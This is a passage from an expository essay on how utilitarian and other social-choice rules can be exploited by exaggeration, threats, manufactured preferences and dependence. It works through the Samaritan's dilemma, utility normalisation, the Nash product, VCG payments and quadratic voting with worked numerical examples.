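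In this formula, an extra unit of money is worth as much to a rich child as to a poor one. Gugl and Leroux (2015), in *The Rotten Kid Theorem and Almost Transferable Utility*, show that the theorem can still hold when money has diminishing returns, provided the parent maximises a suitable sum of the children's utilities. The theorem can therefore apply to a utilitarian parent, as long as her son's actions affect only how much money there is.

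Most actions affect more than money. Suppose the parent has 10 units of money and her son has none, but he can earn 6 by doing a job that itself lowers his utility by 0.7. Each gets ln(x) units of utility from x units of money, so a utilitarian parent always splits the money equally.

| | Money each | Parent's utility | Son's utility | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Son works | 8 | 2.08 | 1.38 | 3.46 |
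| Son doesn't work | 5 | 1.61 | 1.61 | 3.22 |

The son is better off idle, although total utility is lower, because he would bear all the effort of working and get only half of what he earned. His parent could change his mind by promising him a larger share, but once he has done the work, giving him that share would no longer raise total utility. If the job lowered his utility by less than 0.47, he would work anyway. If the job lowered his utility by more than 0.94, total utility would be higher if he stayed home.

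### Stronger feelings get a larger share

The son can also try to change how much his parent wants to give him. As a worked illustration, suppose they have 16 units between them and she maximises

ln(parent's share) + w ln(son's share),

where *w* is the intensity of his feelings about money. His share is then 16w/(1 + w). Raising *w* from 1 to 3 increases it from 8 to 12 and leaves her with 4. He would end up with more money even if the change somehow destroyed up to a third of the family's wealth, because three quarters of anything above 10.67 is more than 8.

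Whether he has exploited her depends on whether his feelings really changed. If he only pretended to enjoy money three times as much, his real utility rises from 2.08 to 2.48, hers falls from 2.08 to 1.39, and the total falls from 4.16 to 3.87, so he has exploited her. If he really has come to enjoy it that much, the total rises to 8.84, and she has simply lost out to someone who gets more utility from the money.

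A real craving is different because it can win him a larger share and still leave him feeling worse. Suppose his utility is *w* ln(share/16), which is 0 if he gets everything and negative otherwise. With *w* at 1, he gets 8 units and has a utility of −0.69. With *w* at 3, he gets 12 units and has a utility of −0.86. He would do better with a feeling that hurt him only if she refused, which would work as an unspoken threat, like Ben's acquired aversion to humming.

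### The Samaritan's dilemma

In his 1975 essay *The Samaritan's Dilemma*, the economist James Buchanan described a benevolent person who can give money to someone who can choose whether to work. The illustrative figures below only rank the outcomes for each person, from 4 (best) to 1 (worst).

| | Recipient works | Recipient doesn't work |
|---|---|---|
| Samaritan gives | Samaritan 4, recipient 3 | Samaritan 3, recipient 4 |
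| Samaritan refuses | Samaritan 2, recipient 2 | Samaritan 1, recipient 1 |

Whatever the recipient does, the Samaritan prefers to give. The recipient knows this, so he doesn't work. If he expected her to refuse, he would work, and she could then help him and get her best outcome. But according to ProMarket, an economics publication, Buchanan thought people had become too "soft" to refuse, because they weigh short-term costs and benefits and can't bear to watch the recipient go hungry until he works. A strict utilitarian agent may foresee the long-term benefit of refusing, but when it meets someone hungry, feeding him usually raises total utility.

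Buchanan's Samaritan gives in order to change the recipient's behaviour and gets no satisfaction from the giving itself, whereas a utilitarian agent doesn't mind idleness as such. *Sado-Masochism in Buchanan's Samaritan's Dilemma. A Constitutional Perspective* argues that if the Samaritan is altruistic enough, there is no dilemma, because the outcome is Pareto-efficient, meaning that no other outcome would make one of them better off without making the other worse off. That is a good reply to Buchanan's complaint that only one side makes an effort, but it doesn't show that the recipient isn't exploiting the Samaritan. If we compare only the two rows of his table, the idle son's choice was also Pareto-efficient, yet the total was lower than it could have been.

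In the model in *Altruism and Strategic Courage. Inside Buchanan's Samaritan's Dilemma*, Samaritans who care more about the recipient are less likely to refuse to help. It is harder to establish how often real recipients respond to help by making less effort. ProMarket considers the problem common but admits that the evidence isn't always clear.

### Spending everything before the rescue

A recipient can also become needy by spending early. Suppose the son has 10 units to live on for two years, and his parent has 10 that she will need only in the second year. Each gets utility ln(1 + x) from spending x units in a year. At the start of the second year, she shares whatever they have left.

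| | Son, year 1 | Son, year 2 | Parent, year 2 | Total utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parent can't help, so son saves half | 5 | 5 | 10 | 5.98 |
| Son saves a third and parent shares | 6.67 | 6.67 | 6.67 | 6.11 |
| Son saves nothing and parent shares | 10 | 5 | 5 | 5.98 |

Total utility is highest if he saves a third of his money. But each unit he saves reduces his spending now by one unit and raises his later spending by only half a unit, so he saves nothing. His utility over the two years rises from 4.07 to 4.19, and hers falls from 2.04 to 1.79. With these figures, his overspending wipes out everything the family could have gained from her generosity. Her gift in the second year still isn't a mistake, because he has nothing by then and giving him 5 units raises that year's total utility from 2.40 to 3.58.

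*The Rotten-Kid Theorem Meets the Samaritan's Dilemma* (Bruce and Waldman, 1990) uses a two-period model of this kind to connect Becker's result with Buchanan's. Becker's model has a single period, so it leaves out children who overspend early to get more later. The two results can hold in the same family. In our example, the son still wouldn't take 1 unit from his parent at a cost of 2 in the second year, because that would reduce his half from 5 to 4.5. Her sharing protects her against theft but encourages him to overspend, because he doesn't have to share what he has already spent.

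She could instead give him 3.33 units at the start and nothing afterwards. He will then spread his 13.33 evenly over the two years, and everyone gets 6.67. But he can now steal from her without losing any later gift. Dijkstra finds that acting first gives the altruist the result she wants if, at the margin, other people's actions affect only themselves. Acting last does so if nobody can change how much of her own payoff she has to give up to raise theirs. If the son can both steal and overspend, neither order gives her the result she wants.

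Giving first also works only if she gives nothing afterwards. If he expects her to share again in the second year, he will overspend again, and a strict utilitarian parent will give him more money.

### When altruists do worse than selfish people

In *Altruism within the Family Reconsidered*, Bernheim and Stark (1988) argue that altruism often makes people exploitable and can lead a family to act in ways that leave everyone worse off. One reason they give is that altruists may be very reluctant to punish someone who breaks an agreement.

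Suppose two neighbours can each cook for the other once a week. Each meal lowers the cook's welfare by 1 and raises the eater's by 3, so if both cook, each gains 2 and the total gain is 4. Two selfish neighbours can keep this up for years if each would stop cooking as soon as the other did. A strict utilitarian would keep cooking even if her neighbour stopped, because every meal she cooks adds 2 to the total. A selfish neighbour can therefore stop cooking and gain 3 a week while she loses 1. The total falls to 2, half of what the selfish pair achieved. Two utilitarians would also reach 4 without any agreement, so the loss comes from pairing a utilitarian with a selfish neighbour.

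Bernheim and Stark note that altruists who expect to be exploited may take undesirable actions to prevent it. For example, a parent might put her savings into a larger house than she wants so that her son can't count on her cash. He then saves more, but both could have been better off if he had saved anyway and she had kept the money to share.

### Threats

Recipients can also threaten the agent openly. In the office, allowing Ann to hum yields a total of 3 and silence yields 0. Suppose Ben threatens to go on hunger strike if the humming continues, which would lower his welfare by 10. If he means it, humming now yields −7, so the agent forbids it. Ben has changed neither his feelings about the humming nor his report of them, but he gains 1 and the total falls by 3, just as if he had exploited the agent by exaggerating.

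The agent may doubt that he would carry out the threat. If he would do so with probability *q*, causing a loss of *L*, humming has an expected total of 3 − *qL*. The agent gives in whenever *qL* is greater than 3, the loss from complying.

| Ben's threat | Loss if he carries it out | Agent gives in if the probability is above |
|---|---|---|
| Go on hunger strike | 10 | 30% |
| Play drums above 100 people who each lose 1 | 100 | 3% |
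| Play drums above 1,000 such people | 1,000 | 0.3% |

Threats to suffer are often hard to believe. Once the humming has continued, Ben gains nothing by going hungry, whereas an acquired aversion would hurt him automatically. Threats to make other people suffer don't have this problem if Ben enjoys drumming or doesn't mind it. He can also enlarge the threat by finding more victims, without suffering more himself. A manager who cared only about Ann and Ben would ignore the drums, but the utilitarian agent cares about everyone who would hear them, so Ben can put pressure on it by threatening any of them.

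Giving in may also lead to further demands. Suppose Ben makes a new demand every week for 50 weeks, and would certainly play the drums to 100 people if the agent refused. Complying lowers total utility by 3 each week, or 150 overall, while a single refusal would lower it by 100 if it ended the demands. But suppose both know there are 50 weeks. In the last week, complying is better whatever happened before, and Ben knows it. A refusal in week 49 therefore wouldn't prevent the final demand, so the agent complies in that week too, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier week.

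Schmidtchen's *To Help or not to Help* reaches a similar conclusion about the Samaritan. Punishing the recipient in a repeated game doesn't solve the dilemma, but delegating the decision can, because it commits the Samaritan in advance. Buchanan saw the same pattern in crime, where victims like the owner of Frank's briefcase may lose less by putting up with a theft than by enforcing their rights.

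Young animals might extract resources in a comparable way without planning anything. Bergstrom describes a genetic model in which one gene controls how an animal behaves when young and another controls how it behaves as a parent. If animals nearly always pass on the two genes together, the young tend to act in their parents' genetic interest. If reproduction often separates the genes, some offspring can "blackmail" their parents into giving them more than is best for the family's reproduction. In this model, evolution doesn't always favour the well-behaved child that Becker's theorem predicts.

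### The happiness pump

Philosophers call someone who will make any sacrifice to make others happier a happiness pump. Such a person is an extreme giver, the counterpart of the utility monster, who is an extreme recipient. Even without a utility monster, a strict utilitarian would keep almost no food for herself if a large enough crowd with ordinary appetites needed it. Feeding them raises total happiness and nobody has exploited her, though she may end up as hungry as everyone else.

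Suppose Ann is a happiness pump. Exploitation begins when other people stop doing things for themselves because she will do them. Ben has a report due every Friday, and writing it on Monday would lower his welfare by 2. If he leaves it until Friday, he can't finish it alone, and missing the deadline would lower his welfare by 8. Ann can finish it for him, which lowers her own welfare by 5. She steps in because 5 is less than 8, so Ben leaves the report until Friday every week, and he doesn't need to lie to her, threaten her or feel anything unusual. Compared with writing it on Monday, this leaves Ben better off by 2 and Ann worse off by 5, so total welfare falls by 3 each week.

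The philosopher Joshua Greene thinks a real happiness pump is almost impossible, because anyone who tried to live this way would soon give up. Ann might rest before then, since a utilitarian has reason to stay fit enough to help people later. Her exhaustion could even do some good, because if Ben knows that she will be too tired to help this week, he writes the report on Monday, when the burden is 2 instead of 5.

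## Would a different way of comparing or adding up utilities stop it?

Ben gets his way over the humming once his aversion outweighs Ann's enjoyment, because the agent adds up feelings at full strength. The agent could instead rescale everyone's utilities before adding them, so that nobody gains influence just by reporting larger numbers. It could also replace addition with a rule that favours the worse off or multiplies people's gains.

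### Putting everyone on a scale from 0 to 1

The simplest normalisation gives everyone's utilities the same range. The agent sets each person's worst option to 0 and their best to 1:

rᵢ(a) = (uᵢ(a) − minᵢ) / (maxᵢ − minᵢ),

where minᵢ and maxᵢ are person *i*'s lowest and highest utilities. It then picks the option with the largest sum of these scaled figures. If Ben multiplies all his reports by ten, the top and bottom of the fraction both grow tenfold, so he achieves nothing.

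*Relative Utilitarianism* (Dhillon and Mertens, 1999) derives this rule from weakened versions of the axioms in Kenneth Arrow's impossibility theorem. Arrow proved that no rule for combining individual rankings into a social ranking can meet a few modest-looking conditions at once. Under one of them, independence of irrelevant alternatives, the social ranking of two options may depend only on how people rank those two. The agent therefore cannot use a third option, such as drilling next door, to judge how much Ben minds the humming. Dhillon and Mertens weaken this condition chiefly by letting the intensity of preferences count, and relative utilitarianism is then the only rule that satisfies their axioms.

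*Revealed Relative Utilitarianism* (Börgers and Choo, 2017) gives a simpler derivation. It starts from Harsanyi's weighted sum, which leaves each person's weight open, and adds three requirements. The relative weight of two people may depend only on those two people's preferences. The weights may not change when people revise only their views of an option that everyone regards as equivalent to some lottery over the others. And the planner must treat everyone alike. If each person's utilities are scaled to run from 0 to 1, these requirements make all the weights equal. Börgers and Choo present the requirements as a description of how a planner might choose, not as moral demands. Their proof doesn't show that everyone's best and worst feelings are equally far apart.

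In the office, humming is Ann's best option and Ben's worst, so humming and silence both score 1, whether Ann's enjoyment is 4 or 4,000. If her enjoyment is 4 and the agent tosses a coin, the expected total is 1.5. Ben can't improve his chances of silence by claiming or acquiring an aversion of 10, but an aversion of 10 that he was born with doesn't improve them either. If he was born with one, the coin toss has an expected total of −3, while a strict utilitarian agent would choose silence and get 0.

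With two options, range scaling counts how many people prefer each one, as the cap on reports did, so three mildly annoyed colleagues would again outvote Ann. An indifferent colleague has no range to rescale and adds nothing to either side, but one with an aversion of only 0.01 to the humming gets a full vote. Ben therefore only has to make one indifferent colleague slightly irritable. Silence then wins two to one, and the total falls from an expected 1.5 to 0. To sway the strict utilitarian agent, Ben and his colleague would have needed a combined aversion above 4.

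### Equalising the variance

MacAskill, Cotton-Barratt and Ord (2020), in *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons*, prefer to equalise how widely each person's utilities spread around their average. The scaled utility is

zᵢ(a) = (uᵢ(a) − meanᵢ) / σᵢ,

where meanᵢ is person *i*'s average utility across the options and σᵢ is the standard deviation, the square root of the variance. Multiplying every report by ten also multiplies σᵢ by ten, so this trick fails again.

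They justify the rule by a principle of "equal say". In their argument, everyone starts out indifferent between all the options and receives the same amount of credit to spend on moving away from indifference. If we measure the distance moved in a straight line, as on a map, equal credit gives everyone's utilities equal variance. Other measures of distance lead to other rules, including range scaling. A second argument also favours variance. It is based on how much a small increase in someone's weight would improve the result by that person's own standards.

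They object mainly that range scaling uses only the best and worst options. Suppose the office has ten possible lunch menus. Ben rates five of them 10 and five of them 0. Ann rates one at 10, one at 0 and the other eight at 5. The choice is between Ann's favourite, which Ben rates 0, and a menu that Ben rates 10 and Ann rates 5. Range scaling gives Ben a difference of 1 and Ann only 0.5, so Ben wins. Variance scaling gives Ben a difference of 2 and Ann 2.24, so Ann wins.

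MacAskill and colleagues mostly discuss moral theories rather than people. In their example, Sophie is 99% confident in a form of utilitarianism whose worst case is ten billion lives of agony, and 1% confident in a theory that absolutely forbids lying. Range scaling counts a lie under the second theory as being as bad as those ten billion lives under the first, so by this method she should tell the truth to a murderer at her door, even though a lie would save her family. In the same way, people gain under range scaling if they treat every annoyance as intolerable.

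Variance scaling discourages this but rewards a different pretence. Ann feels strongly about two menus, and her scaled utilities for them differ by 4.47, whereas Ben's differ by at most 2 for any two menus. If Ben knows which two menus could win, he should claim to love one, hate the other and have no opinion about the rest.

Neither range scaling nor variance scaling prevents the lie in the three-voter scoring example. All three voters' true scores already run from 0 to 10, so range scaling only divides everything by ten. Under either method, the first voter still gets his favourite by scoring the middle option below 6. According to *Intertheoretic utility comparison*, every normalisation that selects Pareto-efficient outcomes is vulnerable to lying unless it makes one person a dictator.

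### Which options set the scale

Ben can also change the scale by suggesting a new option. Suppose he proposes moving Ann's desk to an unheated basement. Ann would hate it, and Ben would dislike carrying the furniture.

| Option | Ann's utility | Ben's utility | Ann, scaled | Ben, scaled | Scaled total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humming | 4 | −1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Silence | 0 | 0 | 0.91 | 1 | 1.91 |
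| Basement | −40 | −1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Nobody wants the basement, but including it as an option makes the difference between humming and silence look trivial to Ann. Silence wins, even though everyone answered honestly. Variance scaling gives the same result.

Gonczarowski and Segev (2024) note in *Quantifying Inefficiency* that Arrow called range scaling "extremely unsatisfactory" because of this sensitivity to options that are worse for everyone. They propose measuring each person's range only over the Pareto frontier, the options and lotteries that nobody can improve on without harming someone else. This excludes the basement, since silence is better for both Ann and Ben, so humming and silence tie again. But if Ben would get a slightly larger office from the move, worth 0.1 to him, the basement is on the frontier. The scaled totals are then 1 for humming, 1.82 for silence and 1 for the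 basement, so his suggestion works again.

The agent could avoid such tricks by setting the scale over every possible option, including those it can't currently choose. *Putting Context into Preference Aggregation* (Peitler and Schlag, 2024) characterises this method and scaling over the current menu with almost the same axioms. Scaling over the current menu means giving up Arrow's unstated assumption that removing an option never changes how the others compare, while scaling over all possible options means giving up part of independence of irrelevant alternatives.

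They defend the wider scale with an example by David Pearce about five children. Under plan X, four of them get 1,001 toys each and the fifth dies of an illness. Under plan Y, the four get 1,000 toys each and the fifth is cured. If these are the only options, X wins by four to one under range scaling. The wider scale also includes outcomes in which one of the other four dies. If one toy is worth a thousandth of the difference in utility between a child's death and their best outcome, X scores 4 and Y scores almost 5.

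The wider scale also helps people who really suffer. Suppose Ann's and Ben's lives could each vary by 1,000 units between the worst and the best they could experience. Humming is then worth 0.004 to Ann and −0.001 to Ben, so the agent allows it. If Ben was born with an aversion of 10, humming counts as −0.01 for him and the agent forbids it. But Ben can get the same result by exaggerating only his aversion to humming, without changing the ends of his scale. He has to exaggerate it more than fourfold, as he did before any rescaling. Acquiring a real aversion also works again.

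The agent would also find it hard to know where humming falls among all the experiences Ben could have. MacAskill and colleagues admit that their preferred version, which averages over the sets of options an agent might face, would be much harder to use, but they reply that they are describing what makes a choice right, not a procedure for making it. The agent still needs a procedure, and would have to get much of the information for it from Ben.

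Using the current menu can also make the agent's preferences go in a circle. Suppose three colleagues rank the office music as follows: jazz, folk, opera; folk, opera, jazz; and opera, jazz, folk. When the agent compares two styles at a time, range scaling becomes majority voting. Jazz beats folk, folk beats opera and opera beats jazz, each by two to one. Someone who charges a small fee for each change can move the office from folk to jazz to opera and back to folk. The strict utilitarian agent would avoid this money pump.

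### More beings and equal say

Giving each being the same scale makes it easier to win by creating beings. Ben needed four creatures that each lost 1 from humming to sway the strict utilitarian agent. With range scaling and two options, one creature that loses 0.001 is enough. Equal-say methods may limit the influence of a mind with very strong preferences, but what Shulman and Bostrom say about rapid copying fully applies to these methods.

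In Peitler and Schlag's market example, the better pricing scheme under rescaled utilities depends on the relative sizes of the groups. A monopolist can charge students $20 and adults $35, or charge everyone $30. The usual measure of consumers' benefit, what they would have been willing to pay minus what they do pay, is $71,250 with separate prices and $82,500 with a single price. If each group's benefit is instead divided by what that group would gain if the product were free, moving to the single price lowers the students' figure from 0.25 to about 0.06 and raises the adults' from 0.25 to about 0.33. Separate prices then score higher overall if the groups are equally large, but the single price scores higher if students make up less than about 29% of the customers.

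One of Shulman and Bostrom's three objections to equal-say methods is that such methods may give a digital thermostat the same weight as a complex mind. An agent that counts only felt preferences can exclude the thermostat if it feels nothing, but would still give a full vote to a mind with the faintest possible feeling.

They also object that these methods ignore the emotional signs by which we judge how strongly people want things. This is the most serious problem for an agent trying to maximise felt utility. MacAskill and colleagues note that someone might rescale a utility monster's preferences for the sake of fairness, while accepting that they really are stronger. That aim is coherent, but an agent that adopts it deliberately ignores some of what the monster feels. An agent that instead claims everyone's range really is equal would be wrong if a true utility monster existed.

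Their remaining objection concerns bargaining power. A person who could do well alone gets no more weight than someone with no alternative, and so may refuse to cooperate. Weights based on bargaining power would give powerful people a reason to cooperate, but Shulman and Bostrom think this comes close to "might makes right". Such weights also give no guidance to people who want to help the vulnerable regardless of what they can offer in return. The risk of refusal matters less to an agent that already controls all the resources, because nobody can opt out.

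### Prioritarianism, maximin and the Nash product

A prioritarian agent favours the worse off by adding up g(uᵢ), where *g* rises more and more slowly as a person's well-being increases. Maximin ignores everyone except the worst-off person. The Nash product, which comes from John Nash's theory of bargaining, multiplies people's gains:

N(a) = (u₁(a) − d₁) × (u₂(a) − d₂) × … × (uₙ(a) − dₙ),

where dᵢ is person *i*'s fallback, the utility they would have without an agreement. If Ben multiplies his utilities by ten, every product grows tenfold and the agent's choice stays the same.

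The table compares these rules when the agent divides 10 units of food between an ordinary person, who gets utility ln(1 + x) from *x* units, and another being. It shows how much the ordinary person receives. The prioritarian rule uses g(u) = 1 − e^(−u/10), and the fallback for the Nash product is having no food.

| Rule | Other being gains 2 per unit | Other being gains 2,000 per unit | Other being starts at −50 and gains 0.01 per unit |
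|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of felt utility | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| Prioritarian sum | 1.5 | 9.95 | 0 |
| Range-scaled sum | 3.2 | 3.2 | 3.2 |
| Nash product | 3.4 | 3.4 | 3.4 |
| Maximin | 8.9 | almost 10 | 0 |

The prioritarian agent stops the ecstatic monster because this *g* has a ceiling, so further happiness hardly counts once the monster is very happy. If *g* were a square root, which has no ceiling, the person would get 1.3 units beside the milder monster and only 0.005 beside the stronger one. Whether prioritarianism protects people from a happy monster therefore depends on how steeply it discounts happiness, but a steep discount also makes prioritarianism more vulnerable to a miserable monster.

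It also creates a new reason to lie. Suppose Ann's and Ben's lives are at 20 in silence, and humming raises Ann's to 24 and lowers Ben's to 19. The prioritarian agent allows the humming. If Ben truthfully says that humming lowers his by only 1 but falsely claims that his life is at 5, the agent forbids it. Under maximin he needn't lie in this case, because humming would make him the worst-off person. If his life were better than Ann's, he would have to pretend that it was worse.

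Range scaling and the Nash product give the same answer in every column because they ignore the size of the other being's feelings. This stops a monster with enormous pleasures, but it gives about two thirds of the food to a creature that barely benefits from it, because the creature's appetite never fades while the ordinary person's does.

The Nash product also gives more to people with a good fallback. Suppose Ann and Ben have 10 units of food to share, and each gets 1 unit of utility per unit of food. With fallbacks of 0, they get 5 each. If Ben could get 4 without an agreement, he gets 7 and Ann gets 3. He also gets 7 if his fallback is 0 but he can credibly threaten to leave Ann at −4 if they don't agree. So under the Nash product, Ben doesn't gain at Ann's expense by having stronger feelings, but he can by having the power to hurt her.

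Peitler and Schlag point out that no social preference obeying the axioms of expected utility theory can produce Nash's solution. Suppose Ann and Ben both want the only ticket to a concert. If the agent gives it to either of them, the product of their utilities is 0, but a coin toss yields ½ × ½ = ¼. If Ann wins the toss and the agent recalculates, tossing again looks better than giving her the ticket. Ben can keep asking for another toss unless the agent commits to the first result.

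### Lying about the shape of one's utility

Ben can't change the outcome under the Nash product by multiplying his utilities, but he can by lying about how quickly his appetite fades. *Distortion of preferences and the Nash theory of bargaining* (Crawford and Varian, 1979) shows that if people may claim any utility curve that doesn't get steeper, each person does best under the Nash product by claiming a straight line, whatever the other person claims.

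To see why, suppose Ann and Ben both really gain ln(1 + x) in utility from *x* units of food. The agent divides the food so that a little more food would raise each person's gain by the same proportion. For an honest person with 5 units, the gain rises at about 9% per unit, because most of the benefit came from the first few units. If Ben claims that every unit is worth the same to him, his rate appears to be 20%, so the agent gives him more.

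| Claims | Ann's food | Ben's food | True total utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both honest | 5 | 5 | 3.58 |
| Ben claims a constant appetite | 3.4 | 6.6 | 3.51 |
| Both claim a constant appetite | 5 | 5 | 3.58 |

When only Ben lies, his utility rises from 1.79 to 2.03 and the total falls, so he has exploited the agent. When both lie, their claims cancel out.

Range scaling can be exploited with a bolder lie. Ben gets 6.8 units by claiming a constant appetite, but he gets more by claiming that he wants 7.7 units and hardly anything beyond that, because each unit up to 7.7 then covers a larger part of his scale. Ann can protect herself by claiming that 5 units would satisfy her completely. If both claim this, they get 5 units each and neither can gain by changing the claim.

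Sobel's *Manipulation of Preferences and Relative Utilitarianism* finds a similar pattern when people divide several goods. One stable result of everyone's misreporting is roughly the division they would reach by trading in a market with equal incomes. With only one good, that would be an equal split. Under certain conditions, every stable result is of this kind. Sobel's *Distortion of Utilities and the Bargaining Problem* (1981) shows that such market outcomes are also stable under a class of bargaining rules that includes Nash's.

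This is much better than having an agent that believes every number it is given, which encourages people to exaggerate without limit. But the agent could have divided the food equally without asking anyone. If one person really gets five times as much utility from food, equal shares yield a total utility of 10.75, while a strict utilitarian agent with accurate information would achieve 12.21.

### Does every rule have its own monster?

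No monster can exploit an agent that always divides food equally among a fixed group of people, because people's feelings don't affect their shares. So the claim, sometimes made, that one can design a monster to defeat any rule is false if taken literally. The table of food shares does give it some support, since each rule in the table gives most of the food to at least one strange being.

The Nash product also limits what one being can take, if the agent may use lotteries and everyone's fallback is 0. Each of *n* people then gets at least 1/*n* of the most they could gain. This is because, at the option with the highest product, no change can raise some people's gains by a larger total percentage than it lowers everyone else's. Moving to Ann's favourite option would lower each other person's gain by at most 100%, so it could raise hers by at most (*n* − 1) × 100%. Her favourite is therefore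 worth at most *n* times what she already has.

The lotteries are essential here. Suppose a being feels nothing until it has eaten 9 units of food. Without lotteries, any division that gives it 9 or less has a product of 0, so the agent gives it more than 9 of the 10 units. With lotteries, the agent can toss a coin and give all the food to the winner.

Even this guarantee shrinks as the number of beings grows. With 999 copies of Ben in the room, Ann can count on only a thousandth of her best outcome. The agent could prevent this by fixing the shares of everyone alive today and giving no share to anyone created later. Ben would then have no reason to create a mind that hates humming, but the agent would also ignore a child born next year who found humming unbearable.

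## Can the agent charge people for expressing strong preferences?

Ben can exaggerate freely because he pays no more for a large claim than for a small one. The agent could instead charge him for whatever Ann loses because of his claim. The theorems showing that an agent can do little better than random dictatorship assume that nobody pays for influence. If people can pay, the agent can give everyone a reason to be honest and still pick the option with the greatest total.

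### Paying for what others lose

The best-known way to charge people for expressing strong preferences is the Vickrey-Clarke-Groves mechanism. The agent asks everyone for their utilities and picks the option with the largest sum. For each person, it then works out what it would have picked without them. Anyone whose presence changes the decision pays an amount equal to the total utility the others lose from the change. Suppose for now that money matters equally to everyone, so that paying 1 lowers anyone's utility by 1.

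If Ann and Ben are both honest, the agent allows the humming. Without Ann it would have chosen silence, so her presence makes Ben worse off by 1. She pays 1 and is still better off by 3. Ben pays nothing, because he hasn't changed the decision. If he claims an aversion of 10, the humming stops and Ann loses 4, so he has to pay 4 to avoid a harm of 1, which leaves him 3 worse off than if he had been honest.

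| Ben's claim | Decision | Ben pays | Ben's utility if his aversion is 1 | Ben's utility if his aversion is 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Humming | 0 | −1 | −10 |
| 3 | Humming | 0 | −1 | −10 |
| 10 | Silence | 4 | −4 | −4 |
| 1,000 | Silence | 4 | −4 | −4 |

The proof that honesty is always best takes only a few lines. Let R(a) be the total utility that everyone except Ben reports for option *a*, and let M be the highest value of R for any option. If the agent picks *a*, Ben pays M − R(a). His utility after paying is therefore

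u(a) − (M − R(a)) = u(a) + R(a) − M.

Ben can't change M, which depends only on what other people report, so he wants the agent to pick the option with the largest u(a) + R(a). If he reports his true utilities, the agent picks that option, whether or not anyone else is telling the truth.

The agent mustn't hand the payments back to the people involved in a way that depends on their claims. If Ben received Ann's payment, he would claim an aversion of 3.9. The humming would continue, but Ann would have to pay him 3.9. The agent can spend the money on strangers without losing utility. If it destroyed the money, the total would fall from 3 to 2.

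Lalley and Weyl, in *Quadratic Voting*, report that Vickrey's own warnings and later experience both suggested that his exact scheme was usually impractical. One weakness is collusion. Suppose a colleague, Carl, also dislikes the humming at 1. Ann's enjoyment of 4 outweighs the men's combined 2, but if Ben and Carl each claim 5, the agent forbids the humming and the total falls from 2 to 0. Neither man pays, because either claim alone would have beaten Ann's 4. But Carl has to trust Ben, because if Ben claims only 1, Carl must pay 3 and Ben gets the silence for free. One person registered under two names could make both claims without having to trust anyone.

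### Paying for an acquired aversion

The payment also discourages Ben from making himself hate the humming, provided he thinks about it beforehand. In the earlier model, he loses *k* in acquiring a real aversion of 10. The agent then forbids the humming and charges him 4. By his original preferences, he has avoided a harm of 1 and lost 4 + *k*, so he is worse off by 3 + *k*. The proof covers this case too, because a real aversion of 10 leads to the same decision and payment as a falsely reported one.

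After the change, humming would hurt him by 10, so he will gladly pay 4 to stop it. The payment therefore does little to prevent aversions that people acquire without weighing the price. A child who grows up among people who can't stand humming will pay as willingly as someone born with sensitive ears. But if such aversions spread because they make people richer or more powerful, having to pay for them should slow their spread.

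Someone else may also benefit from Ben's aversion. Suppose Carl spends a month pointing out how maddening the humming is, until Ben's aversion to it reaches 10. Ben's preference now changes the decision, so he pays 3 (Ann's loss of 4 minus Carl's gain of 1), while Carl gets silence for free.

### Why the price of votes should be quadratic

Quadratic voting replaces these individually calculated payments with a fixed price list. People buy votes for or against a proposal, and *v* votes cost *v*², so two votes cost 4 and ten cost 100. The side with more votes wins.

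Suppose each vote raises Ben's chance of getting his way by *p*, and getting his way is worth *u* to him. If he buys *v* votes, his expected gain is

pvu − v².

Another vote is worth *pu* to him and costs about 2*v*, so he buys votes until *pu* = 2*v*, which gives him *pu*/2 votes. If *p* is the same for everyone, a person who cares four times as much buys four times as many votes, and the side with the greater total intensity wins.

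When *p* is 0.1 and Ben's aversion is 1, he buys 0.05 votes, for an expected gain of 0.0025. If he instead bought 0.5 votes, as he would with an aversion of 10, he would pay 0.25 for an expected benefit of 0.05.

Other price lists don't have this property. In the table, Ann values humming at 4 and each of her colleagues dislikes it at 1, so the agent should allow the humming if she has three colleagues and forbid it if she has five. The table gives votes as multiples of the number one colleague buys.

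| Cost of *v* votes | Ann's votes | Against three colleagues | Against five colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| v^1.5 | 16 | Humming, 16 to 3 | Humming, 16 to 5 |
| v² | 4 | Humming, 4 to 3 | Silence, 5 to 4 |
| v³ | 2 | Silence, 3 to 2 | Silence, 5 to 2 |

If the price of extra votes rises too slowly, a few passionate people overrule everyone else, and if it rises too fast, the result depends more on how many people hold a preference than on how strongly they hold it. Lalley and Weyl point out that only a quadratic price makes the cost of one more vote rise in proportion to the number already bought.

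The derivation assumes that everyone has the same *p*, judges it correctly and acts alone, and that money matters equally to all of them. *Nash Equilibria for Quadratic Voting* (Lalley, 2014) shows that the first assumption is false, because when voters respond sensibly to one another, some have a better chance than others of changing the outcome. It also proves that the resulting loss becomes negligible as the electorate grows, so it matters little in a city but could matter in an office of two. Mistakes about *p* may matter more in practice, since anyone who overestimates it tenfold buys ten times too many votes.

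Unequal wealth causes a larger error. If Ben is so rich that money matters a tenth as much to him as to Ann, he buys ten times as many votes as she would for the same intensity. His aversion of 1 then outvotes her enjoyment of 4 by ten votes to four. *Voting Squared* (2015) argues that quadratic voting should improve equity, because majority rule ignores how much people care. Quadratic voting may help a minority with strong feelings and average incomes, but it doesn't help poor people whose opponents are rich.

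Groups can also get a discount. Ben pays 100 for ten votes, but ten friends who buy one vote each pay 10 in total. Ben could pay that lower price by giving each friend the money for a vote.

### Spending votes instead of money

MEDLab's *Quadratic voting* describes two ways to deal with unequal wealth. One is to redistribute the money people pay for votes. The other is to give everyone the same number of credits, which they can spend only on votes. Credits work only if people vote on several decisions, because nobody would save any credits for later if there were only one. With several decisions, Ben has to give up influence over something else to gain influence over the humming.

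In *Storable Votes*, Casella (2002) proposed a simpler version for committees that meet regularly. Members get one vote per decision but can save it for a later one. Suppose Ann values humming at 4, while Ben and Carl each dislike it at 1. The office must also set the thermostat. Ben and Carl disagree about the setting, with 4 at stake for each, and Ann doesn't mind. Majority voting forbids the humming two to one, for a total of 0. If each person has two votes to divide between the decisions, Ann spends both on humming, and Ben and Carl spend theirs on the thermostat. The humming continues, for a total of 2. Ben could force a tie over the humming by moving both his votes, but on average he would gain 0.5 there and lose 2 on the thermostat.

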